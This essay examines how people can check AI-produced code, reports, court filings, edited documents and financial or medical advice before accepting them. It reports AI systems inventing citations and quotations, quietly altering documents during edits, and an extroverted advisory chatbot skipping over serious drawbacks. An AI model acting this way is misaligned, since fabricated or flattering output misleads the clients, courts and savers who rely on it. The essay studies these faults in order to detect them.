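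Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to have agents redo fixes that developers made before 2021, then compare how technical debt grows from release to release. They have published the plan but no results. They will measure debt with automatic code analysis, so the study should show how the code's structure diverges, but not whether anyone finds the code harder to change.

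### When people make the next change

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with 151 people, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whichever kind of solution they started from. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% lower with AI help. So the first developers apparently saved time without noticeably slowing the next ones or lowering the quality of their code, although the study could have missed a small effect.

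This doesn't contradict CodeThread, because the two experiments tested different ways of working. Borg and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Their participants worked alongside an assistant and could correct its suggestions, whereas the CodeThread agents wrote code that nobody read. A human developer may also notice strange input handling and fix it before building on it. Borg and colleagues' experiment supports accepting AI-assisted code from a developer who has worked through it, but it provides much less evidence about merging an agent's pull request because the tests pass.

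### Tests with models of late 2026

In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with recent models. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and others each wrote libraries for 15 tasks from descriptions of what the libraries had to do. Three less capable models then used these libraries to write programs for 242 problems. For comparison, the same three models wrote programs for the same problems with established human-written libraries, and with no library at all.

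The programs passed 84.1% to 86.6% of their tests on average, whether they used any of the libraries or none. They differed in simplicity, scored so that 100 means as simple as an expert's solution. Programs built on Opus 5.5's libraries averaged 64.5, those built on the human-written libraries 61.5, and those without a library 46.3. Programs built on DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries averaged 42.0, which made them less simple than programs written without a library.

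The best current model can therefore write libraries that are as easy to use as established human ones, at least for other agents. But in 11 of the 15 tasks the agents reproduced the main ideas of the human library, which they had probably learned in training. A team's own program will often have no well-known counterpart to copy. The agents in this experiment also only had to use the libraries, never change them, and the researchers say the benchmark does not measure maintainability.

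The experiment also gives a good example of a late fault in one of its tasks, a library for reading the options that a user types after a command. Users would expect such a library to accept shortened option names, but 24 of the 33 agent-written versions had no easy way to do this. Those versions scored 16.7 points lower on problems that needed the feature. A principal who checked only for the capabilities named in the specification would have found nothing missing.

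Recent models have made little progress at extending their own code. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra at a very high effort setting solves 32 stages (16.3%), compared with 29 (14.8%) for GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 reaches 14.3% at best. Astra's code is half as verbose as GPT-5.5's, and less verbose than the average human repository if the scoring has not changed. But its erosion is slightly worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.49.

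### Code that nobody on the team understands

A second problem is that nobody on the team may know how the accepted code works, even when it is well designed. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls this loss of shared understanding *cognitive debt*. *Intent debt* is her term for the lack of a record of what the code was meant to do and why.

The idea is plausible, since people usually learn a program by writing it and reading each other's changes. In at least one company, the software firm that cut back on human review, people now read fewer of those changes. But this doesn't show that they understand the program less well, and there is little evidence that teams do. Borg and colleagues name cognitive debt as a risk for future research to study but offer no data on it.

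The experiment couldn't have detected whether AI help reduces developers' understanding of the code they write, because everybody in the second phase was new to the code. A better test would bring the original developers back after a month and have them and some newcomers extend the same solutions. The original developers should be faster, but if AI help reduces understanding, their lead should be smaller on the solutions they wrote with AI.

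Agents also repeat work when they don't know what a program already contains. In the library experiment, Orlanski and colleagues examined 13,562 lines in which agents had rebuilt something themselves. Of those lines, 41% duplicated a library function that was broken or hard to find.

A new agent session often has no access to the conversation that produced the code, so any reasons nobody wrote down are lost. A team can avoid intent debt fairly easily by saving the original request with the pull request, along with a few lines on which alternatives the author rejected and why. Cognitive debt is harder to avoid because somebody has to take the time to learn the code.

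### Will better models clean up?

There is a serious argument for not worrying much about technical debt. How much work it causes depends on who makes the next change, and coding models are improving quickly. A tangled module that would take a developer a week to reorganise today may take next year's model a few minutes. A team that puts a lot of effort into clean code now may be putting it into work that models will soon do quickly.

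The argument is strongest for code that rarely changes. Suppose that in six months a better model can remove the shortcut that saves three hours and adds half an hour to each change, and that a person needs an hour to check the result. If the module changes every two months, the shortcut will have added an hour and a half of work by then. Checking brings the total to two and a half hours, so the team still comes out half an hour ahead. With two changes a month, the total is seven hours, and the team should have done the work properly at the start.

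The studies above don't settle the question. CodeThread's models come from a single generation and work on their own code, as do the models on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard. Opus 5.5's good libraries show that new models can write better code, but not that they can repair old code with little effort.

A convincing experiment would take code that agents wrote in 2025, along with human versions of the same work, and have each new generation of models extend both. If the argument is right, the gap in success between the two should shrink with each generation and almost disappear. Cleaning up, checking and extending the old code should also take less effort than writing it well originally would have. The tests would have to be hidden from the models, since reorganising a program can easily change what it does. If the gap stayed the same while the models got better at everything else, that would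 be strong evidence against the argument.

Even a very capable model will not be able to repair everything. In the Go example, the agent's function never stored the heartbeats, so no later model can recover them. Other users may also have come to rely on a program's odd behaviour by the time somebody wants to correct it.

### A trial extension before sign-off

A team can run a small version of the direct test before it accepts a substantial piece of work:

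1. Before the work begins, write down three changes that the project is likely to need within a year. Don't show them to the agent that will do the work.
2. When the work is ready and passes its tests, pick one of the three at random. Write tests for it, and include some missing or malformed inputs.
3. Give the task to someone who did not write the code. This can be a developer, or a different agent in a new session. They should get the code and its documentation, but not the conversation that produced it.
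4. Record how long the change took, how many files it touched, which existing tests it broke, and what the person had to ask because the code didn't make it clear.
5. Have the person who will be responsible for the code explain how the changed part works. If they can't, the team should fix that before sign-off, even when the trial succeeded.
6. Send any faults back to the original author, then run one of the other two changes on the corrected version.

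An agent can run this kind of trial cheaply. On the SlopCodeBench leaderboard, a stage costs about $1 to $8 with Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, though the programs are small and the figure excludes human time.

Trying the code out may also improve it. In one part of the library experiment, Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to sketch programs that would use its library, include working examples, and have other agents try the design. The library's score, which combines correctness and simplicity, rose from 44.1 to 46.4, and the cost of designing it rose from $4.51 to $8.24. The researchers tested these instructions only together, so the trials may not account for all of the improvement.

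One successful trial is weak evidence that code can be built on. If 30% of likely changes would fail on a piece of code, a single trial still succeeds 70% of the time, and three different trials all succeed 34% of the time. Detecting a penalty of about six points, the size that two of the four CodeThread models showed, takes hundreds of repetitions. Trials are most useful for finding the worst cases, such as a search tool that needs a complete rewrite to support a second language.

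The results are easier to interpret with a comparison. For an important component, a team can have two different agents build it, run the same trial on both versions, and accept the one that was easier to extend.

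## Finding errors in reports, filings and edited documents

A report can't be run like a program, so the closest a reader can come to testing it is to look up a source or redo a calculation. Often nobody does either until after the client has accepted and published it.

### Two reports from Deloitte

The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars for a 237-page review of the computer systems that automatically penalise welfare recipients. The Associated Press (2025) and Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describe what happened next:

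- July 2025: The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the report on its website.
- Late August: The Australian Financial Review reported that it contained multiple errors. Its source was Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law.
- 3 October: A revised version, dated 26 September, replaced the original. It disclosed the use of an AI system, Azure OpenAI, and left out the invented references and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.
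- 7 October: The department said that Deloitte had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report. He noticed the first because he knew the work of Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, and the report credited her with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The department had probably read the report for its findings without looking up the references, and an invented title looks just like a real one.

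Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the report's substance, findings or recommendations, and the department agreed. Rudge said the report cited his colleagues' work, which its writers had not read, as "tokens of legitimacy". He thought the false quotation was worse, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. Senator Barbara Pocock called for a full refund.

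If a report can lose a reference without any change to its argument, the reference wasn't supporting anything, and the claim beside it needs support from somewhere else. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, a US court took this view in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, holding that deleting the fake cases from a lawyer's brief while leaving the statements of law in place did not correct it. A client in the department's position can ask for a list of the claims each false reference was cited for, the real evidence for each claim, and the recommendations that depend on it. Deloitte may well be right that its findings stand, but without that list the client has to take this on trust.

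A similar case in Canada took longer to come out. Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page Deloitte report on health care staffing in May 2025, and the Independent, a local news outlet, reported its faults about six months later. The government had paid nearly $1.6 million for the report, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). The report cited papers that do not exist, some of them under the names of real researchers. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of the six people listed as her co-authors.

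Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations. This defence is harder to accept than in the Australian case, because the Independent found that the report had used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. The client probably missed the made-up papers for the same reason as in Australia.

In both cases, outsiders found the fault. Rudge and Tomblin Murphy could recognise an invented work almost immediately because they knew the field or were cited as its author. A client could check for invented works before sign-off by e-mailing a few of the cited authors.

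### Court filings and rulings

Court filings get more hostile readers, since the other side gains from finding a fault. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions where a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. Vaquill reports that the total was 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587.

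The total tripled in just over nine months, but the database grew by about five decisions a day before and after May. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research that found fewer new cases worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The problem may have stopped growing, but the drop in the latest quarter could also mean that some decisions have not been counted yet.

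Judges have issued faulty rulings too. On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later wrote to Neals that the defendants' lawyers had sent a letter on 22 July listing false quotations in the opinion and cases whose outcomes it had gotten backwards. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that, according to what one of the lawyers told the court, other litigants had cited it as precedent by then.

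Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes on 20 July 2025. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and attributed to the law phrases it did not contain. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later, and the judge replaced the order. The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. A news site questioned that citation the same month, but an appeals court did not throw out the judge's later injunction and reassign the case to another judge until October 2026.

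In a passage quoted in The Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the appeals court objected that Wingate had cut the false facts from the order without explaining why it should stand without them. Deloitte's clients also faced the question of whether a document should stand once its false material is removed. Both judges said their staff had used AI, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

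Charlotin's database records similar outcomes elsewhere. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that relied on nonexistent authorities, and in May Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order.

### Invented references in research papers

Peer reviewers have less to gain than opposing lawyers from looking up a reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and its staff checked the references the software flagged. They found 100 references that were probably invented, in 53 papers, or about 1% of the papers scanned. Each of those 53 papers had passed three to five reviewers.

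*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. The number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026 at the one conference it could compare across years.

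These surveys are a better guide to frequency than the court cases, because they include papers that nobody had complained about. But they check only whether each reference exists, so a paper that passes can still misdescribe every source it cites.

### What a spot check can find

A principal with a long list of references may check a few at random. If a share p of the references is false and the principal checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false reference is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

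| Share of references that are false | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 5% | 40% | 45 |
| 2% | 18% | 114 |
| 1% | 10% | 230 |

The formula assumes a list much longer than the sample. The chance of finding a false reference is slightly higher when the list is short. If 10 references in a list of 100 are false, 10 random checks have a 67% chance of finding at least one. The affected NeurIPS papers had about two invented references each. If such a paper cites 50 works, a reviewer who looks up 10 at random has a 36% chance of finding at least one of them.

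A small sample of references with no errors is weak evidence that the rest are real. If the principal checks 10 references and all are real, they can be 95% confident only that no more than about 26% of the list is false. If they check 30 and all are real, that limit falls to about 10%. The sample also has to be random, because the first 10 references in a report may be the famous ones that an AI system is least likely to get wrong.

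There is usually no need to sample when checking whether sources exist, because software can search for every title in a few minutes and a person can look up the ones it fails to find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking legal work this way. Some real sources are missing from the databases, so a failed search doesn't prove that a source was invented. But if even one source is confirmed to be invented, that is a good reason to send the whole report back, since whoever included it cannot have read it.

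### The faults that sampling misses

Random checks work when there are many similar items and a fair number of them are faulty, but they are likely to miss a single wrong figure. If a report contains 400 numbers and one is wrong, checking 20 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

Checking a list of items, such as references and figures, may not catch a faulty inference. Suppose a report recommends online clinics because a visit costs $40, against $90 in person. The references are real and both figures match their sources, but the $40 leaves out the doctors' pay. Including it would bring the cost to $95, so the recommendation is wrong.

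The principal can choose these checks better by starting from each recommendation, listing the few figures and claims that would change it if they were wrong, and checking all of them. In the clinic report, that means asking what each of the two costs includes.

Some questions take far more time to answer than others. The times below are rough guesses.

| Question | How to answer it | Time for each item |
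|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search a library or court database | Seconds to minutes |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the text of the source | Minutes |
| Does the source support the claim? | Read the relevant part | Ten minutes to an hour |
| Is the figure right? | Redo the calculation from the data | Minutes to days |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Ask an expert who can think of other explanations | Hours to weeks |

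Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) describes a Colorado tax dispute in which a man representing himself cited some real cases with correct details but misdescribed what they decided. In one instance, he gave the opposite of the actual outcome. Looking up that case would have confirmed that it existed, but only reading the decision would have revealed the error.

Checking the references also doesn't reveal faults in other parts of a document. A New Mexico lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise a murder trial and filed an appeal brief that contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. Every legal citation in such a brief could be genuine. To find the fault, somebody has to compare the summary with the trial transcript, which is the work the lawyer was trying to avoid.

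### Damage to documents that were already correct

Principals also ask AI systems to edit documents that are already correct. The system may make the requested changes well but also alter other parts of the document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this kind of damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using pairs of edits that should cancel out.

In one test, a model splits a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original, so any change in meaning is an error, and the researchers don't need a human answer for comparison. They chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and tested 19 models on documents from 52 kinds of work. For each kind, they wrote a program to score how much of the meaning survived. In a recipe, for example, changing 200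 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it.

After 20 edits, the three best models had lost about 25% of the score on average, and all 19 models together had lost about half. These are results for the three best:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe error by 2 edits | Runs with a severe error by 20 edits |
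|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |

A severe error here is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. Such errors accounted for about 80% of the damage, while many round trips were nearly perfect. Someone who checks the first few edits carefully and then relaxes could therefore miss the severe errors. With GPT 5.4, 86% of runs had no severe error in the first round trip, but more than half had one by the end.

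The better models also did more of their damage by altering content than by deleting it. A reader may notice a page missing from a ledger, but a changed amount is much harder to see.

Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. Scores were lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Four models scored an average of 6 points lower when given tools for reading files, writing them and running code, although the researchers used only a basic set-up and say that a more sophisticated one might do better.

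The 25% figure does not predict results in an ordinary office, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult edits and few people ask for 20 major rearrangements of a document without looking at it. The score is a weighted measure of meaning, so 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, and scores had been rising fast, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. The experiment is better evidence that occasional serious errors are hidden in long stretches of good work.

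A principal can guard against much of this by keeping the original. After a small edit, a program that compares the two versions will show every line that changed, including those that should not have. After a large rearrangement, nearly every line will differ, so it is better to compare what should stay the same, such as the number of entries in the ledger and their total. Asking another model to compare the versions is less reliable. When Laban and colleagues tried general measures of similarity, including a judgement by GPT 5.4, none captured more than 25% of the variation in their own scores.

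### Polished work with little in it

An AI-written memo can be fluent, well organised and free of false statements but too vague to act on, so the person who receives it has to work out what it means or redo the job. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues called this "workslop" in a 2025 Harvard Business Review article. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US workers, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and respondents estimated that they spent nearly two hours on each case.

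The survey shows that many people recognise the experience, but it can't establish how much time they lose to it. Respondents had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and they estimated the lost time from memory. Someone who has just read a description of workslop may also remember more of it. The survey did not measure how much time the same people lose to bad memos colleagues write without AI, or how much time the senders saved. BetterUp, which ran the survey with Stanford researchers, sells coaching to employers and so has a commercial interest in workplace problems.

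A company could get better evidence by having colleagues record how long they spent repairing each document in a random sample, and only then telling them whether AI was involved. For a single document, the principal can ask the recipient what they would do differently after reading it. The work has failed if they would do nothing differently, even if every sentence is true.

### Why the public cases are mostly invented references

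A fault becomes a public case only if somebody notices it, can prove it and has a reason to speak up. An invented reference easily meets these conditions, because a reporter can confirm in an afternoon that it doesn't exist, and the author has no defence. A doubtful assumption in a cost model is harder to prove. Checking it may require the underlying data and an expert, and the author can argue that the assumption was reasonable.

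Suppose 100 accepted reports contain an invented reference and 300 others contain a serious error of analysis. If outsiders expose 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, the public will hear about 20 invented references and 3 bad analyses. Invented references would make up 87% of the known cases but only 25% of the faulty reports.

Court records are less lopsided because opponents read the cited cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. In 53% the case did not exist, in 26% the filing misdescribed a real case, and in 20% it contained a false quotation. But opponents look only for faults they benefit from exposing, such as fake cases. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that quietly hurt the client, and the other side has no reason to point out that a brief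 missed its best argument.

The public cases can't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted reports and filings went unchallenged. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work. If use is anywhere near that common, the 2,184 decisions might be a tiny fraction of AI-assisted filings, but they might also be a small fraction of the faulty ones. The trend is hard to interpret too, because if lawyers now run every citation through a checker, fake cases will become rarer while misread cases and weak arguments stay as common as before.

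Estimating how often accepted work contains faults requires checking work that nobody has complained about. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer, and found that they hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates describe the tools' answers before any lawyer had corrected them, and the tools have changed since. An organisation that buys many reports could estimate the rate in accepted work by picking 30 at random each year and paying an expert to check their main conclusions and references. If 6 of the 30 had a serious fault, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 39%. That interval is wide, but the estimate would include faults that are never reported in a newspaper or brought before a judge.

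## Judging financial and medical advice whose results come years later

An expert rechecking an old report can settle most questions within weeks because its sources and data already exist, but an expert judging financial or medical advice often has to wait for the result, which may take decades.

### A fee of one percentage point

Suppose a client has $100,000 to invest, and two plans put it into the same mix of shares and bonds, which grows by 6% a year before fees. The first plan costs almost nothing, while the second uses funds whose annual fees reduce the growth to 5%. After a year, the client has $105,000 under the second plan instead of $106,000, and an ordinary week in the stock market can change the balance by more than that $1,000 difference.

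The gap grows to 9% after 10 years. After 30 years, the client has about $432,000 instead of $574,000, which is 25% less:

1 − (1.05 / 1.06)³⁰ ≈ 0.25

A client who pays in the same amount every year loses less, about 16%, because the fee applies to most of that money for fewer than 30 years.

The client can find this fault by looking up the charges before accepting the plan, without waiting 30 years for the results. But the fee would be worth paying if the second adviser's investments earned two points more than the first plan's. Checking an adviser's skill by looking at the returns takes far longer than most people expect.

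### Why returns cannot grade an adviser soon

Suppose an adviser's portfolio earns an average of *a* more per year than an index fund (a cheap fund that holds the whole market). The gap between the two varies from year to year, with a standard deviation of *s*. Over T years, the average gap has a standard error of s/√T. Statisticians usually start to take a difference seriously at about two standard errors, which the adviser reaches when a = 2s/√T. Solving for T gives:

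T = (2s/a)²

With an advantage of 1% and noise of 5%, that is 100 years.

| Yearly advantage | Noise of 2% | Noise of 5% | Noise of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64 years | 400 years | 1,600 years |
| 1% | 16 years | 100 years | 400 years |
| 2% | 4 years | 25 years | 100 years |

Even these figures are optimistic. An adviser with a true advantage of 1% and noise of 5% has only an even chance of being two standard errors ahead after 100 years, and needs about 200 years for an 80% chance. After the five years or so that a client might wait, the same adviser will be behind the index fund about a third of the time.

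Very bad advice shows up in returns quickly. With noise of 5%, a plan that loses 10 percentage points a year to charges and bad trades reaches the threshold in one year.

Looking at more clients helps less here than it does elsewhere. The earlier estimate that 80 clients per adviser are enough to tell two advisers apart assumed that each client's luck was independent of the others'. People who follow the same investment advice tend to own the same shares, so their good and bad years coincide, and 80 of them may provide little more evidence than one. A ten-year record of an AI adviser would also mostly cover models that nobody uses any more.

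The client therefore has to judge the advice itself, mostly at sign-off:

- **Fees.** Add up everything the plan costs each year, including the charges inside the funds, and work out what that comes to by the end of the plan.
- **Risk.** Ask how much the plan would lose if shares fell by 40%, and whether the client could afford to wait for them to recover.
- **Fit.** Check the plan against the client's debts, income, dependants and the date when they will need the money.
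- **Reasons.** Ask why this plan is better than a simpler and cheaper one. A reason that depends on the client's tax rate is easy to check, while one that depends on which shares will rise next year is close to a guess.

It also helps to save the question, the answer and the name of the model. Without this record, anyone who looks back after a crash or a boom will be tempted to judge the decision by its outcome, which may have been luck.

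### Whether clients can tell good advice from bad

Reviewing advice at sign-off works only if clients can judge its quality. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether people can judge how well advice fits an investor. They recruited 64 people at a university and got usable data from 60. Each participant read a short story about an investor, such as someone who wants steady dividends from well-established companies, and played that person. A language model asked questions to learn the investor's preferences, then discussed four stocks with the participant, who ranked them.

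A financial expert had already scored each stock by how many of the investor's three preferences it met, so the researchers could measure how suitable each participant's choices were without waiting for returns. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the participant and the expert put the stocks in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Swapping two neighbouring stocks lowers a perfect score to 0.8.

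| Adviser | Agreement with the expert | When the adviser had learned most preferences | When it had not | Willingness to use it (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the client | 0.11 | – | – | 5.3 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 | 5.5 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 | 5.5 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 | 4.9 |

One group of participants tried a personalised adviser and one other. They made better choices with the personalised adviser but rated the two similarly for trust, usefulness and understanding of their needs. Another group tried an extroverted adviser and one other. They made worse choices with the extroverted adviser, which used more positive words and tended to skip over serious drawbacks, but they were more willing to use it again.

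The study had only about 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference in ratings. The preference for using the extroverted adviser is strong enough that it probably isn't due to chance, even though the researchers asked seven questions about each adviser. But they report no test of whether the extroverted adviser really led to worse choices (0.12 against 0.26), so the claim that people preferred the worse adviser is only partly supported. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which was small even in 2024. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't make clients better at noticing the ones that remain.

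The third and fourth columns of the table show that participants did badly when the adviser had misunderstood what they wanted. This may be partly because people who confuse growth stocks with value stocks will both describe their preferences badly and rank stocks badly. Still, a client can check for misunderstandings by asking the chatbot to list its assumptions about their circumstances before it recommends anything. The client can then correct the list, since people know their own debts and plans much better than they know stocks.

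### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Another way to avoid the wait is to simulate the years that follow the advice. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write the questions they would put to an AI adviser about spending and investing. They then simulated people who earn money, lose jobs, invest and grow old. For each year of a simulated life, they took a question from a respondent in similar circumstances, put the simulated person's finances into it and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the answer into amounts to save and invest.

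The advice was mostly sensible. Nearly all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and they owned diversified share funds and reduced their shareholdings after 45. Many real respondents had saved very little at any age. The chatbot also raised important subjects that people had not asked about. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), only 6% of respondents mentioned how easily they could get at their money, but 83% of the answers did. This is good evidence that a chatbot will do more than tell people what they want to hear about their finances.

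Some of the faults would take decades to matter. The advice led people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough savings, and to spend too little of their money in retirement. It also let portfolios drift with the market. Suppose a client starts with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and shares grow by 8% a year and bonds by 3%. Without rebalancing, the portfolio will be 75% shares after 15 years, when the client may be close to retirement. A 40% fall in shares would then cost 30% of the savings instead of 24%. Each year's advice could look fine on its own, so the client would notice the drift only by comparing the current mix with the original plan.

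Another fault shows up only when answers to different clients are compared. The model recommended putting more into diversified share funds when the researchers added "I am a man" to a question than when they added "I am a woman." Stated gender accounted for about a third of the gap between men and women in those recommendations, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote. MIT Sloan puts the total effect on simulated wealth at age 60 at nearly $60,000, or about 4%. Lower wealth doesn't prove that the advice was worse, because shares are risky and some people are better off with fewer of them. But gender is a poor guide to who those people are. A client can test for this fault by asking again in a new conversation, with only their gender left out or changed.

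Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. All of these results come from simulations, not from people who followed the advice. The simulated people do exactly what the chatbot recommends every year, in markets that behave like those of the past.

Evidence about real savers is much weaker. In a *Financial Planning Review* study reported by the Star-Telegram, workers who had consulted AI tools were 75% more likely to save for retirement than those who had sought no advice. People who already intend to save are more likely to look for advice, so the tools may have had no effect. The study also counted automated investment services and chatbots together.

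### Comparing chatbots with human advisers

A chatbot with these faults may still be better than the alternatives. For many people, the realistic alternative is no adviser. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers are often expensive and can give poor advice, and that some have conflicts of interest or commit misconduct. Human advisers also give men and women different advice.

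Takayanagi and colleagues compared language models with a human expert, who interviewed nine participants and correctly identified 23 of their 27 preferences (85%). The models averaged 70%. They did about as well as the expert with investors who wanted growth and nearly as well with those who wanted income. Most of the gap came from the risk-taking investor, whose preferences participants found hard to explain (53% for the models, 89% for the expert). The expert only did the interviews, so the study doesn't show whether people choose better stocks after talking to a human.

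One clear advantage of a human adviser is that the client can often hold them responsible. The *Mills Review*, from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, places public chatbots outside financial regulation. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* adds that a tool built to give financial advice would probably be covered. In an FCA survey of 666 UK investors aged 18 to 40, summarised in the law firm Katten's *Charlotte Hill Discusses FCA Findings on Young Investors*, 44% wrongly thought that financial information from AI was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected the national compensation scheme or ombudsman to help if AI advice went wrong. Even with a regulated adviser, the time limit for a claim may pass before the client discovers the fault.

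### Early measurements that stand in for late results

Medical researchers often can't wait for the result they care about either, so they use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that predicts a much later result. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and the shrinking of a tumour for longer survival.

A treatment may improve a surrogate measurement that predicts a result without improving the result itself. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. Somebody eventually has to wait for the real result to find out whether a surrogate can be trusted for a new treatment.

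The financial studies above also used surrogates. An expert's ranking of stocks and a simulated balance at age 60 both stand in for the money a real client might one day have.

In breast screening, the earliest surrogate is the number of cancers that radiologists find. A higher number is not always better, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and finding those only leads to unnecessary treatment. A later measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which are tumours that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the scan but the radiologist missed them, which makes them latent faults. Others grew afterwards, so no reader could have found them. The rate can therefore never reach zero, and it means little without a comparison group.

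### What two more years added to a screening trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI measured interval cancers after AI-supported screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, AI software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect tumours.

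According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, early results showed that the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, and that screening found 29% more cancers with no increase in false alarms. But they didn't show how many of the extra cancers mattered. At an interim count, the AI group had 41 more cancers than the control group. Of those 41, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do.

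The interval cancers took another two years. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly larger than 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
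| Interval cancers of types other than the least aggressive | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

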